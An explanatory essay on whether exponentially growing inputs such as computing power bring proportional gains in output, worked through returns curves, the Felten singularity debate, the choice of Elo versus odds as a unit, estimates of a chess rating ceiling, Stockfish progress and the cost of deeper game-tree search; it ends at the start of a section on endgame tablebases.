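# Does exponential growth in a technology's inputs bring proportional growth in its outputs?

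## What it means for output to keep pace with input

Many of the resources that go into modern technology have grown exponentially for decades. A quantity grows exponentially when its increase over each period is proportional to its size, so that it doubles in a fixed time. The best-known example is the number of transistors on a computer chip, which has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend known as Moore's law. Computing power and research spending have grown in a similar way. Forecasters often use these trends to predict future capability, reasoning that because the input doubles on schedule, the output will too.

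Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, disputed this inference in a series of posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he assumed that the speed and capacity of computers had doubled every 18 months for roughly fifty years, which makes 33 doublings and a gain of about ten billion times. In his next post, he observed that this gain had not made people ten billion times happier. He argued that people do not value computing power for its own sake but have to turn it into things they do value, such as better health, and that those efforts all seem to run into sharply diminishing returns.

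The round number makes the input's growth look more certain than it is. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes a doubling time that lengthened from one year to two, with 18 months as an intermediate value. Over fifty years, a two-year doubling time gives a factor of about 34 million, about 1/250 of Felten's figure. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gets almost the same factor, about 33 million, by comparing the best chips of 1972, which had 3,500 transistors, with those of 2022, which had 114 billion.

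Thorstad uses that factor much as Felten used his. If the intelligence of computers were proportional to their hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and anyone who accepts this needs to explain what "intelligent" means here. That is a fair demand, but it also applies to Felten's example, since nobody has a scale on which "ten billion times happier" has a clear meaning. Both examples make proportional growth look implausible, but they don't measure how far output fell behind, which would require a unit of output.

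### Returns curves and difficulty curves

The input here is the resource whose growth someone has observed: computing operations, transistors, data, money or researchers. The output is the performance or result people want from the technology, measured in a named unit, such as degrees of error in a temperature forecast. The choice of unit affects the answer because anyone can rescale a measure that grows linearly so that it grows exponentially, as Felten conceded to his critics in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018).

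A returns curve, which economists call a production function, gives the output for each amount of input. The difficulty curve is its inverse and gives the input needed to reach each level of output. The difficulty curve is often easier to think with, because an engineer who wants a better forecast or a stronger chess program asks how much input the next improvement will require.

Suppose the input grows at a constant rate g, so that after t years it is C(t) = C₀·e^(gt), where C₀ is the starting amount. Let q be the output, or quality. How q changes over time then depends on how steeply the input needed to reach q rises as q increases.

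On one kind of difficulty curve, every further step of quality multiplies the required input by the same factor. In symbols, C = a·e^(kq), where a is a constant and k sets the steepness. Equating the input available with the input required, and taking logarithms, gives

q(t) = q₀ + (g/k)·t

Quality rises linearly, by g/k units a year, although its input grows exponentially. The corresponding returns are logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in the input adds the same amount of output.

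On another kind of curve, the required input rises as a power of quality, C = b·q^n, where b is again a constant. The same substitution gives

q(t) = q₀·e^((g/n)·t)

Quality now grows exponentially, at the rate g/n. The returns curve is a power law, in which output is proportional to the input raised to the exponent 1/n. Economists call this exponent the elasticity, the percentage change in output for a one per cent change in input. If n is 2, output takes twice as long to double as the input does; if n is 10, it takes ten times as long. Only when n equals 1 does output multiply by the same factor as input, which is what proportional growth means. (With n below 1 output would outrun input. Nothing in the algebra forbids it.)

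Under logarithmic returns, elasticity is 1/(kq), where q is quality and k is a constant, so it shrinks as quality rises. Thorstad distinguishes relative from absolute growth. A move from 1 to 2 equals a move from 2 to 4 in relative terms and a move from 2 to 3 in absolute terms. If returns are logarithmic and input grows exponentially, quality rises by the same absolute amount each year, so its relative growth declines every year.

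### A worked example

An input that grows fivefold a year for four years ends 625 times larger. The table shows the output under four returns curves. The logarithmic curve adds one step of output for each tenfold increase in input, and the other three start at an output of 1.

| Year | Input | Logarithmic returns: steps gained | Exponent 0.1 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
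| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.7 | 1.17 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.4 | 1.38 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 125 | 2.1 | 1.62 | 11.2 | 125 |
| 4 | 625 | 2.8 | 1.90 | 25 | 625 |

If output grows as a power of input, a 625-fold increase in input raises output 1.9-fold at an exponent of 0.1, 25-fold at 0.5 and 625-fold at 1. If output instead rises by one step for each tenfold increase in input, the same increase adds 2.8 steps. Doubling output takes four times the input at an exponent of 0.5 and 1,024 times the input at 0.1.

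Over a short period, power-law returns with a small exponent are also hard to distinguish from logarithmic returns. If inputs grow fivefold each year and the exponent is 0.1, output rises by 0.17, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.28 times its starting level in the first four years, and a little noise in the data would hide the acceleration. But after twenty years, a straight line drawn through those four years would put output at about 5.5 times its starting level, while the power law would put it at 25 times.

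In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) fitted power laws to five fields that had used exponentially growing amounts of computing. The exponents were between 0.02 and 0.11, compared with recent estimates of 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of physical capital on national output. A tenfold increase in the input would change the result by 5 to 29 per cent at the exponents for computing, and raise it by 78 to 151 per cent at the exponents for capital. The comparison is rough, since an exponent fitted to a chess rating depends on where the rating scale puts its zero. But a power law does explain how tiny returns per unit of computing can accompany decades of visible progress, because the growth rate of output is the exponent multiplied by the growth rate of the input, and computing grew very fast.

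### Where logarithmic returns might come from

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many dissimilar, one-off problems. Returns follow this pattern if the resources needed to solve each problem vary by orders of magnitude, the benefits vary less widely, and people solve the easiest problems first. Suppose a field has ten problems that take 1 unit of resources each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100. The first ten solutions take 10 units in total, the first twenty take 110 and all thirty take 1,110, so each roughly tenfold increase in total resources yields ten more solutions.

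A single problem can give the same curve in expectation. Cotton-Barratt defines a problem's difficulty as the amount of resources needed to solve it, with no success below that amount. If researchers know only that the difficulty lies between a million and a billion dollars, and think each tenfold band in that range is equally likely, every tenfold increase in spending across the range adds one third to the probability of success. The smooth curve describes the researchers' uncertainty, since the actual result is still all or nothing.

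The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reached the law from the other direction in *Scientific Progress* (1978). He observed that first-rate discoveries accumulated linearly while the resources of science grew exponentially, and deduced that returns must be logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than this early in a field's life and lower late on. There is some evidence for the higher early returns. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) compared manpower with the number of first-rate contributors in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. Logarithmic returns fitted the mature disciplines, but a square-root law (a power law with exponent 0.5) seemed to fit their early phases better. First-rate contributors are an uncertain proxy for progress, as Cotton-Barratt notes, but a forecaster who assumes logarithmic returns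 in a young field may still greatly underestimate how much progress additional inputs will bring.

In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the intelligence of an artificial intelligence model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He also called the economic growth ahead "astonishing". The two claims are compatible only if intelligence and economic value are different outputs, and equal gains in intelligence can bring increasingly large gains in economic value.

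### Two senses of growing difficulty

People who say that progress is getting harder may mean that each further improvement takes more resources than the last. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The early catches come from the shallows, and later ones take hours or days. The discovery of the chemical elements followed the same pattern. A seventeenth-century experimenter found phosphorus in his own urine, whereas element 117 required a nuclear reactor in Tennessee to make the berkelium target, a particle accelerator in Russia to bombard it with calcium, and an international team. These examples describe movement along a fixed curve, on which difficulty rises with progress. A team that stops adding resources keeps the level it has reached.

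People may also mean that the same task gets harder over time because the easy cases run out. The difficulty curve then shifts, and a constant input yields less each year. Thompson and colleagues found this for oil wells, which became harder to locate with any given amount of computing. If the input needed for a fixed level of quality rises at a rate d, part of the input's growth only maintains existing quality. Quality then grows at (g − d)/k units a year under logarithmic returns, and at the exponential rate (g − d)/n under a power law. If d exceeds g, quality falls even while the input grows exponentially.

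Total spending and results are not enough to distinguish rising costs per improvement from a moving curve. Thorstad cites figures showing that each billion inflation-adjusted dollars the American drug industry spent on research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Running out of easy discoveries would cause such a decline, but Cotton-Barratt doubts that it explains all of it. The cause matters for forecasting because rising costs per improvement slow progress, while a moving curve can reverse it.

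### Progress per year and progress per unit of resource

A trend line shows progress per year, while the returns curve shows progress per unit of resource, so the two can have different shapes. In the linear case above, the annual gain g/k depends on both the growth of the input and the steepness of the difficulty curve, so a steady annual gain is not enough to determine either one.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) separates the long-run growth rate into two factors, the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. The density of computer chips kept doubling every two years, but the number of researchers needed to achieve this rose more than 18-fold from the early 1970s. Because the growth rate held steady, research productivity by this measure fell by a factor of about 18.

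Forecasts based on time and forecasts based on input differ little as long as the input grows at a constant rate. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared two rules for predicting the cost of a technology. A generalised Moore's law has cost falling exponentially with time. Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft production, has cost falling as a power of cumulative production (everything made so far). Wright's law forecast only slightly better across 62 technologies. The reason, which Sahal had identified earlier, is that cumulative production tends to grow exponentially. If it grows at rate g while cost falls at rate m, then cost also follows a power law in production with exponent m/g, so the data fit both rules equally well.

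The rules give different forecasts when growth in the input slows. Suppose cost halves with every fourfold increase in cumulative production. While cumulative production doubles every year, cost halves every two years, and both rules fit. If cumulative production then doubles only every three years, a forecast based on time alone still has cost halving every two years, but under Wright's law halving takes six.

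### Base rates and reference classes

Past cases can help when nobody knows the returns curve of the technology at hand. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the present one to learn from. A base rate is how often, or how strongly, something happened across that set. Nagy and colleagues treated their 62 technologies as draws from one ensemble, which let them estimate typical forecasting errors for a technology with only a short record. Scott Alexander makes a looser claim of the same type in Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018). He argues that constant progress from exponentially growing inputs should be the null hypothesis, or what to expect without evidence against it. He calculates that if economic growth had scaled with the number of researchers, a 25-fold increase in researchers would have raised the growth rate from 2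 per cent in 1930 to 50 per cent. His cases, which run from crop yields to marathon records, support the view that output usually grows more slowly than input. They are weaker evidence for logarithmic returns specifically, because a power law with a small exponent would also rule out 50 per cent growth. The method doesn't work for some problems because they have no clear reference class. Cotton-Barratt contrasts proofreading a book, where thousands of similar pages give a good estimate of the work, with building an economical fusion reactor, where it is hard to say which past tasks were of similar difficulty.

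## How the unit of measurement decides the shape of the curve

Felten's main example of exponential inputs bringing modest results was computer chess. In the second of his posts for Princeton CITP, in January 2018, he showed a graph of the best programs' ratings, which had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years. Hardware had improved exponentially over the same period, and he wrote that algorithms had too. He concluded that exponential gains in the inputs had brought only linear gains in playing skill.

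The graph's vertical axis was the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A win earns one point and a draw earns half a point. If the players' ratings are R_A and R_B, player A's expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The formula is simpler when written as odds, meaning A's expected points divided by B's:

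odds = 10^((R_A − R_B)/400)

A lead of 100 Elo points gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, or an expected score of 64 per cent. A lead of 200 points raises the expected score to 76 per cent. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* introduces the scale with the example of a 400-point lead, which gives odds of 10 to 1.

### The same games on other scales

Some of Felten's readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. In his next post for Princeton CITP, he made their objection precise with an alternative scale he called ExpElo, which would exponentiate every Elo rating and predict results from the ratio of two ratings instead of the difference. ExpElo would make exactly the same predictions as Elo, but a graph that is a straight line in Elo would be an exponential curve in ExpElo.

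How fast the exponential curve grows relative to the input depends on the slope. One estimate from the history of computer chess is that each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by 10^(242/400), or about 4. The table applies that slope to a program playing against its original version.

| Computing power | Elo points gained | Odds | Share of points | Square of the odds |
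|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 242 | 4.0 | 80% | 16 |
| 100 | 484 | 16 | 94% | 263 |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 | 98.5% | 4,266 |

Every column describes the same games. Measured in Elo points, returns are logarithmic. The odds grow as computing power raised to the power 242/400, or about 0.6. When computing power grows exponentially, the odds therefore do too, but less than proportionally. Doubling the odds takes about 3.1 times the computing power, and multiplying them by ten takes about 45 times. The share of points flattens out as it nears 100 per cent.

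The last column grows faster than computing power, with an exponent of 1.2. Exponentiating a rating requires a choice of base, and Elo's predictions don't determine which base to use, so this column is no more contrived than one that uses another base. Raising 10 to the power R/400 gives the odds, and raising it to R/200 gives their square. With R/242, output would grow in proportion to computing power. All three scales give equally good predictions once the formula accounts for the base. So anyone who says that chess strength has "really" grown exponentially also has to specify which exponential they mean.

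There is a stronger case for measuring output in odds than in the other units, because people can observe odds directly, as points won for each point lost. Measured in odds, the elasticity is 0.6, far higher than the exponents Thompson and colleagues fitted to their five fields, which were at most 0.11. Much of the difference comes from the unit. A rise in chess rating from 3,000 to 3,300 multiplies the odds by 5.6, but in a power law fitted to ratings it is an improvement of only 10 per cent.

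### Is one scale more natural?

Felten answered that the right metric is the most natural measure of what people mean by intelligence at the task, and that for chess this is Elo. Arpad Elo had proposed his rating system long before the argument about AI, and chess officials had adopted it. The US Chess Federation's player classes, such as expert and master, each span 200 Elo points.

This history shows that nobody designed the scale to make computers' progress look slow. It is weaker evidence that a step from 1,400 to 1,600 represents the same amount of skill as a step from 3,400 to 3,600, because the federation defined its classes on the rating scale in the first place. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives a more practical reason why the builders of chess machines used Elo. Success meant beating the best human players, and chances to play them were scarce, so the builders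 needed to forecast their machines' strength on the human scale. (Kenneth Regan is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who studies the quality of chess moves.)

Sami Liedes, a reader who commented on Felten's post, argued that chess players can only be ranked by strength, so any numerical measure of their quality is arbitrary and its growth rate is evidence of nothing. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess, but that many other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images that a recognition system gets wrong. Another reader doubted that this solved the problem, because it isn't clear that a student who scores 75 per cent on a mathematics test is 50 per cent better at mathematics than one who scores 50 per cent.

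Liedes's claim is a little too strong, because Elo ratings contain more information than a ranking. If A scores three points for each of B's, and B scores three for each of C's, the Elo formula predicts that A will score nine for each of C's. Actual games can refute that prediction, which a ranking alone couldn't make. But ExpElo makes the same prediction, so the extra information can't settle whether growth was linear or exponential.

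Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, had made a similar point about intelligence in general in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), where he argued that whether its growth is exponential depends entirely on the scale used to measure it. He then assumed that some reasonable scale exists and rested his scepticism about runaway machine intelligence on other arguments. His objection weakens Felten's claim that growth in chess skill was merely linear as much as it weakens claims that intelligence will grow exponentially.

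### Anchors outside the scale

A unit is less arbitrary when people already use it for other purposes, as they do with degrees of error in a temperature forecast, money and hours of human work. Saving two hours of a person's work is worth roughly twice as much as saving one, so equal steps on the scale have roughly equal meaning. Measuring AI systems by the length of task they can complete, in human working time, uses a unit of this kind.

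Chess ratings can be partly anchored to the quality of the moves. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) estimated playing strength from moves instead of results, using strong chess programs as judges. In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), Regan reported an almost perfectly linear relation between players' Elo ratings and their average error, with an R² above 0.995 (1 would mean every point lay on the line). His lecture notes, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), also report a linear relation for the share of moves that match a strong program's first choice.

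These results support Felten better than the history of the rating system does. Across the range of human players, equal steps in Elo remove roughly equal amounts of error. However, according to the 2025 notes, the method reaches the limit of its resolution at about 3,100 Elo, below the level of today's best programs. Average error is also only one possible unit, and a forecaster who cared about halving the error would use its logarithm and get a different curve.

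Some chess positions offer a firmer standard because perfect play is known. Researchers at Moscow State University used a supercomputer to tabulate it for every position with seven or fewer pieces, including some where the win takes more than 500 moves. Regan proposed testing AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, on such positions. An error rate measured against the tables has a true zero, which is perfect play, but it covers only the end of the game.

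Progress can also be measured in computing time. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, described the improvement in version 17 partly this way, saying that someone upgrading from version 14 could analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. The Computer Chess Index (2026), which tests successive versions on one type of processor, puts version 17 between 61 and 113 Elo points above version 14, depending on the time allowed for each game. The time saving is more useful to a player who pays for hours of analysis, while the rating difference is more useful for predicting the result of a match between the two versions.

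The purpose of a forecast largely determines which unit to use. Elo suits a forecast of when a program will beat the world champion, because the champion has a rating that the program's trend line will cross at some date. The odds are more informative for forecasting how often a much weaker opponent will still take a point. At a lead of 726 points the opponent gets 1.5 per cent of the points, and another 242 points would cut this fourfold, to about 0.4 per cent. On a graph of the program's own score, the same change would be a barely visible rise from 98.5 to about 99.6 per cent.

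### Perfect play as a ceiling

Changing the unit can turn a straight line into an exponential curve, but it can't remove a maximum that is finite on the new scale. Walsh gives an example of growth that never stops but stays below a limit. If each generation of a system improves by half as much as the previous one did, the system may never exceed double its original intelligence.

Felten expected chess programs' ratings to reach a maximum soon. A player who errs on 1 per cent of her moves makes about one error every two fifty-move games, and Felten treats half of her games as perfect. Against an opponent who never errs, she scores 50 per cent in those games and at worst loses all the others, so she scores at least 25 per cent overall. The Elo formula rates a player who scores 25 per cent about 200 points below her opponent, so nobody can be rated more than about 200 points above her.

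He took the rating of perfect play, about 3,600, from Regan's research. He put Stockfish at around 3,400 and AlphaZero at perhaps 3,500. Since the best ratings had risen by about 50 points a year, he expected them to keep rising for only a couple of years and then level off.

Regan's figure rested partly on the conjecture that a slightly randomised version of a top program could score at least 10 to 15 per cent against any strategy. That would put the rating ceiling about 300 to 370 points above that program. He started from Stockfish's rating of 3,226 in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), because he thought TCEC ratings were closer to the human scale, and arrived at 3,500 to 3,600. The testing group CCRL rated the top programs above 3,400, and the same reasoning from there would give roughly 3,700 to 3,800.

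Felten seems to have mixed the two scales. His 3,400 for Stockfish is close to the CCRL figure, but his 3,600 for perfect play depends on the TCEC one. As a result, he put Stockfish about 200 points below perfect play, or four years away at 50 points a year, while Regan's reasoning put it six or seven years away.

Peter Gerdes, a reader of Regan's post, questioned whether perfect play has a single rating. A player who wants the highest rating would choose the perfect moves that steer opponents into positions where they are likely to go wrong. Gerdes thought that 3,600 might be a good estimate for practical programs but far too low for a player with unlimited resources. Regan replied that his conjecture already covered such strategies, which is why he randomised the program. A future program that scored over 90 per cent against the randomised program would refute the conjecture.

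Later estimates of the ceiling are wider and mostly higher. Regan, in 2025 notes for the University at Buffalo, estimates 3,500 to 4,000, and puts the ceiling no higher than the 3,800s if Stockfish 17 can score 25 per cent against every possible opponent. The underlying data don't narrow the range much, since one fitted line gives a rating of 3,193 when extended to zero error, while another gives more than 5,000 when extended to a perfect match with the judging program's moves. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, guesses a maximum near 4,000, reasoning that chess is a draw, so a strong enough player can always avoid losing. There are good reasons to believe in a ceiling, but an uncertainty of 500 points is ten years of progress at 50 points a year.

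The room for improvement above human level also varies between games. By the end of 2017, DeepMind's programs stood more than 1,500 Elo points above the best human players in Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but less than 700 points above them in Western chess. *Truth From Zero?* attributes the difference to the frequency of draws in chess. A given rating difference predicts the same score in chess and Go, but a forecaster who used chess to estimate how far machines could surpass people at Go would have been wrong by at least 800 points.

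### Did chess ratings level off?

The Computer Chess Index provides a check on Felten's forecast. Because it tests every version of Stockfish on the same type of processor, the gains come from better software. The table gives the average yearly gain in Elo points for three lengths of game. Each player starts with the time shown and gets a little extra time for every move.

| Period | 8-second games | 60-second games | 144-second games |
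|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 to April 2022 | 90 | 75 | 48 |
| April 2022 to January 2026 | 24 | 6 | 17 |

For four years after the forecast, progress continued at about the old rate or faster. The largest single gain came in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to evaluate positions. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* an estimated gain of about 130 points over the previous version, more than two years of progress at the historical rate. Growth then slowed sharply, as Felten had predicted, but later than he expected.

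Stockfish also gained 268 to 470 points between February 2018 and January 2026, depending on the length of the game, which is more than the 200 points that separated it from perfect play in his figures. The comparison is loose, because a program has more room to improve in quick games on a modest processor than in long games on powerful hardware.

The latest version in the index has a rating of 3,627 in 60-second games, but its closeness to the 3,600 ceiling is mostly a coincidence. The Stockfish project explains in its answers to common questions that a rating has meaning only relative to a reference within one group of opponents, and different groups use different references. The index gives Stockfish 18 between 3,553 and 3,665 points. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives the same version 3,829 points in Chess324 and 4,093 in Fischer random chess,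 both variants that shuffle the starting positions of the pieces.

Draws make the slowdown harder to interpret. Nearly all games between top programs now end in draws when they start from balanced openings, which compresses the rating differences. In an example from the Stockfish project, a program that wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79 scores 58.5 per cent, which is a lead of only about 60 Elo points. Testers can widen the gap by starting from positions that favour one side, so the measured rate of progress partly depends on the openings they choose.

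Uski, a hobbyist, ran 100-game matches between two versions of Stockfish without prepared openings and reported the results in *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*. At one minute per player, plus a small allowance for each move, 98 per cent of the games were draws, and at two minutes all of them were. He concluded that progress is over and declared chess solved. But the same result would be expected if both versions misjudge the same positions, since neither would exploit the other's mistakes.

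The developers still find steady improvement in their own tests. They measured a gain of up to 46 points for Stockfish 18 over version 17, compared with 10 to 31 on the index. In September 2026 they announced a further gain of up to 44 points for Stockfish 19, which won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost. The levelling-off that Felten predicted is therefore clear for results from ordinary openings, at least in the longer games. The flat curve probably understates how much the program is still improving for people who use it to analyse difficult positions.

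### From error rates to value

Even a natural measure of performance may not be a measure of what the performance is worth. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* takes up tasks such as face recognition, where performance is an error rate. Felten assumes that the machine's error rate falls exponentially while the human rate stays constant, and that the two cross at a time t*. A right answer is worth R and a wrong answer is worth less, W. If people always use whichever of the two is more accurate, the average value of a decision is

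V = R − (R − W)·e

where e is the lower of the two error rates. Suppose that people err 5 per cent of the time, that each error costs $100, and that the machine's error rate starts at 40 per cent and halves every two years.

| Year | Machine's error rate | Cost of errors per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | $5.00 |
| 2 | 20% | $5.00 |
| 4 | 10% | $5.00 |
| 6 | 5% | $5.00 |
| 8 | 2.5% | $2.50 |
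| 10 | 1.25% | $1.25 |

The machine improves at a constant exponential rate, but it saves nothing until it passes human accuracy in year 6. Half of all the savings it can ever bring arrive within the next two years, and three quarters within four. The gains then fade because few errors remain to remove. Over several decades, the savings look like a single step. Extrapolating from the first six years would predict no savings, and extrapolating from years 6 to 8 would predict far too much.

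The step is this sharp only because the model assumes that people use either the machine or the human, never both, and that the two cost the same. One commenter pointed out that machines and people may make different kinds of errors. If so, a machine that is worse overall could still be useful before t*, because people could recheck the cases where it disagrees with a person. A cheaper machine could also be useful before t*. One that errs 6 per cent of the time costs $1 more per decision in errors than a person does, so it is worth using once it saves more than $1 per decision in wages. Felten noted that a better solution to one task may make other tasks easier, and that people may use more of a service as it improves. Either effect would add value after t* that the model leaves out.

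The model also describes only one task at a time. Another reader asked whether a sudden step from less useful than people to nearly perfect was what others mean by a singularity. For a single task such as chess, the step changes little, as Felten had argued. For an economy, the outcome depends on when machines surpass people at each task and how much each task is worth. If those dates are spread evenly over a century and the tasks are equally valuable, the many small steps add up to a nearly straight line. If most of the dates fall within a few years, total value rises abruptly, even though the machines' error rates have been falling at the same steady rate.

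## Search problems: why looking further ahead costs exponentially more

Chess ratings rose in a nearly straight line while computing power grew exponentially, partly because of how a chess program chooses a move. The program considers each legal move, each reply to that move, each answer to that reply and so on, then estimates which side is better off in the positions it reaches. Computer scientists call these branching possibilities a game tree. One player's move is a ply, and the number of legal moves at each ply is the branching factor.

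With a branching factor of b, a tree that is d plies deep ends in b^d positions. Thompson and colleagues use the example of a game with ten moves at each ply, where looking four plies ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six plies ahead takes a million. Read the other way, a program that can examine C positions sees to a depth of

d = log C / log b

Search depth therefore grows with the logarithm of computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1/log₁₀ b plies, where b is the branching factor. That is about 0.65 plies at a branching factor of 35, typical of chess, and about 0.4 at 250, typical of Go. If computing power doubles every two years, a program that searches the whole tree gains one ply about every ten years in chess and every sixteen in Go.

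### Alpha-beta pruning

A program can find the best move in a tree without examining all of it. Alpha-beta pruning skips the parts that can't affect the choice, so it returns the same answer as a full search. Suppose White is choosing between moves A and B, and higher scores are better for White.

1. The program examines every reply to A and finds scores of 5, 3 and 8. Black would choose the reply that leads to 3, so A is worth 3.
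2. It turns to B and finds that the first reply leads to a score of 2.
3. Black can now hold White to 2 after B, so B is worth at most 2, whatever the other replies lead to.
4. The program skips those replies and plays A.

Alpha-beta pruning is named after two limits that the program updates as it searches. Alpha is the score White can already guarantee, and beta is the most Black has to allow White. The program abandons a line as soon as the two limits meet.

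How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it had started with B, it would have had to examine every reply to both moves. In the best case, it always tries the strongest move first. To prove that a position is worth v, it must then show that White can get at least v, which requires checking one move at each of White's turns and every reply by Black. It must also show that White can't get more than v, which requires checking one reply at each of Black's turns and every move by White. Each proof branches only at every second ply, so it ends in b^(d/2) positions when d is even. The two proofs share one position, so the program evaluates 2b^(d/2) − 1 final positions in total.

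With 35 moves at each ply, this reduces a four-ply search from 1.5 million final positions to 2,449, and an eight-ply search from 2.25 trillion to 3 million. Because b^(d/2) equals (√b)^d, the best case cuts the branching factor to about its square root, from 35 to 5.9. A tenfold increase in computing power then adds 1.3 plies instead of 0.65. The program can search twice as deep for about the same work, but each further ply still multiplies the work by a fixed factor.

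Modern chess programs also shorten or drop lines that merely look unpromising, at the risk of missing a good move. *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, lists the number of positions that each version examined from the start of a game to reach each depth. Stockfish 17 examined 0.6 million positions to reach depth 20, 6.3 million to reach depth 30, 41 million to reach depth 40 and 423 million to reach depth 50. Each further ply took about 24 per cent more positions on average, and each further ten plies took roughly seven to ten times as many. These depths are nominal, because the program follows most lines less far than the number suggests.

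### What another ply is worth

Researchers measure how much deeper search improves play by having a program play against a copy of itself that searches one ply deeper. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists seven published self-play experiments, most of them of this kind. In the first, in 1982, the computer scientist Ken Thompson found that his program Belle gained an average of 246 Elo points per ply between depths of 3 and 8, with no sign of diminishing returns.

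Thompson's matches had only 20 games each. By Heinz's statistical method, a score of 75 per cent over 20 games is compatible with a true lead of about 40 to 480 Elo points. Heinz argued that detecting diminishing returns would take at least 1,000 games per match. He had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 14,650 games against itself, using each opening position twice, with the colours reversed the second time. The last column of the table excludes draws.

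| Depths in plies | Games | Elo gain | Draws | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 159 | 31% | 4.2 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 169 | 36% | 5.6 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 137 | 40% | 4.4 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 118 | 45% | 4.0 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 112 | 48% | 4.1 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 101 | 51% | 3.8 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 84 | 52% | 3.0 |

The gain from an extra ply halved between the second match and the last. Heinz concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the gains were smaller at 9 to 12 plies than at 6 to 8. In *Self-Play*, Haworth recalculated the statistics and found somewhat stronger evidence than Heinz had claimed. If each ply multiplies the work by a similar factor, a constant gain per ply would mean that Elo rises with the logarithm of the work, so a shrinking gain means that it rose more slowly than that.

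Comparing gains one ply at a time is the better way to measure the effect of more computing power, because each extra ply multiplies the work. A contributor quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* page objects that the fair comparison for a 6-ply search against a 5-ply one is 12 against 10, because both give one side a 20 per cent deeper search. By that standard returns didn't diminish, since adding Heinz's last two gains suggests a lead of about 185 points for 12 against 10, more than the 159 for 6 against 5. But the larger lead takes two extra plies, and the second multiplies the work again.

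Draws are a more serious complication. One participant in the forum discussion *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* suggested that the decline could be an artefact of the higher draw rate between strong players, and another found a much smaller decline when he left draws out. Heinz's figures partly support this. The ratio of wins to losses fell much less than the Elo gain did, and only in the last match was it clearly lower than in the first.

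rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* (2021) tested thinking time instead of depth. Eleven engines played against themselves, with one side getting twice as long per move, in a study that ran to 35,750 games. The table gives the Elo gain from each doubling for four of them.

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
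| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2,900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

A gain of 120 Elo points doubles the odds, so an engine that gains 120 points each time its thinking time doubles gets proportional returns when output is measured in odds. Fruit came close to this at every doubling. Stockfish 14 fell far short, scoring 66.8 per cent, or odds of about 2 to 1, when it had sixteen times as long per move as its opponent.

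Excluding draws reverses the order. In the first doubling, the copy of Stockfish 14 with more time to think won about 13 per cent of the games and lost under 3 per cent, or about five wins per loss, while Fruit had fewer than four. In an older test in *Useful data*, a copy of Stockfish with eight times as long to think won 561 games and lost 5, but 434 draws limited its lead to 218 Elo points. More thinking time still makes a strong engine much less likely to lose, though it seldom turns a draw into a win.

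Diminishing returns also vary with the game and the program. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) reported that a program searching an extra ply scored a steady 80 per cent or so in chess, while the benefit of the extra ply declined in Othello and checkers. Guid and Bratko later ran three chess programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, and found that diminishing returns depended on how good the position was for either side and on how well the program evaluated positions. A forecaster therefore can't apply one engine's gain per doubling to a much stronger engine.

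### Endgame tablebases

An endgame tablebase, such as Moscow State University's, records perfect play for every chess position with up to a given number of pieces, counting the kings. A program builds it by working backwards from checkmates. The number of pieces is an exact measure of the output.

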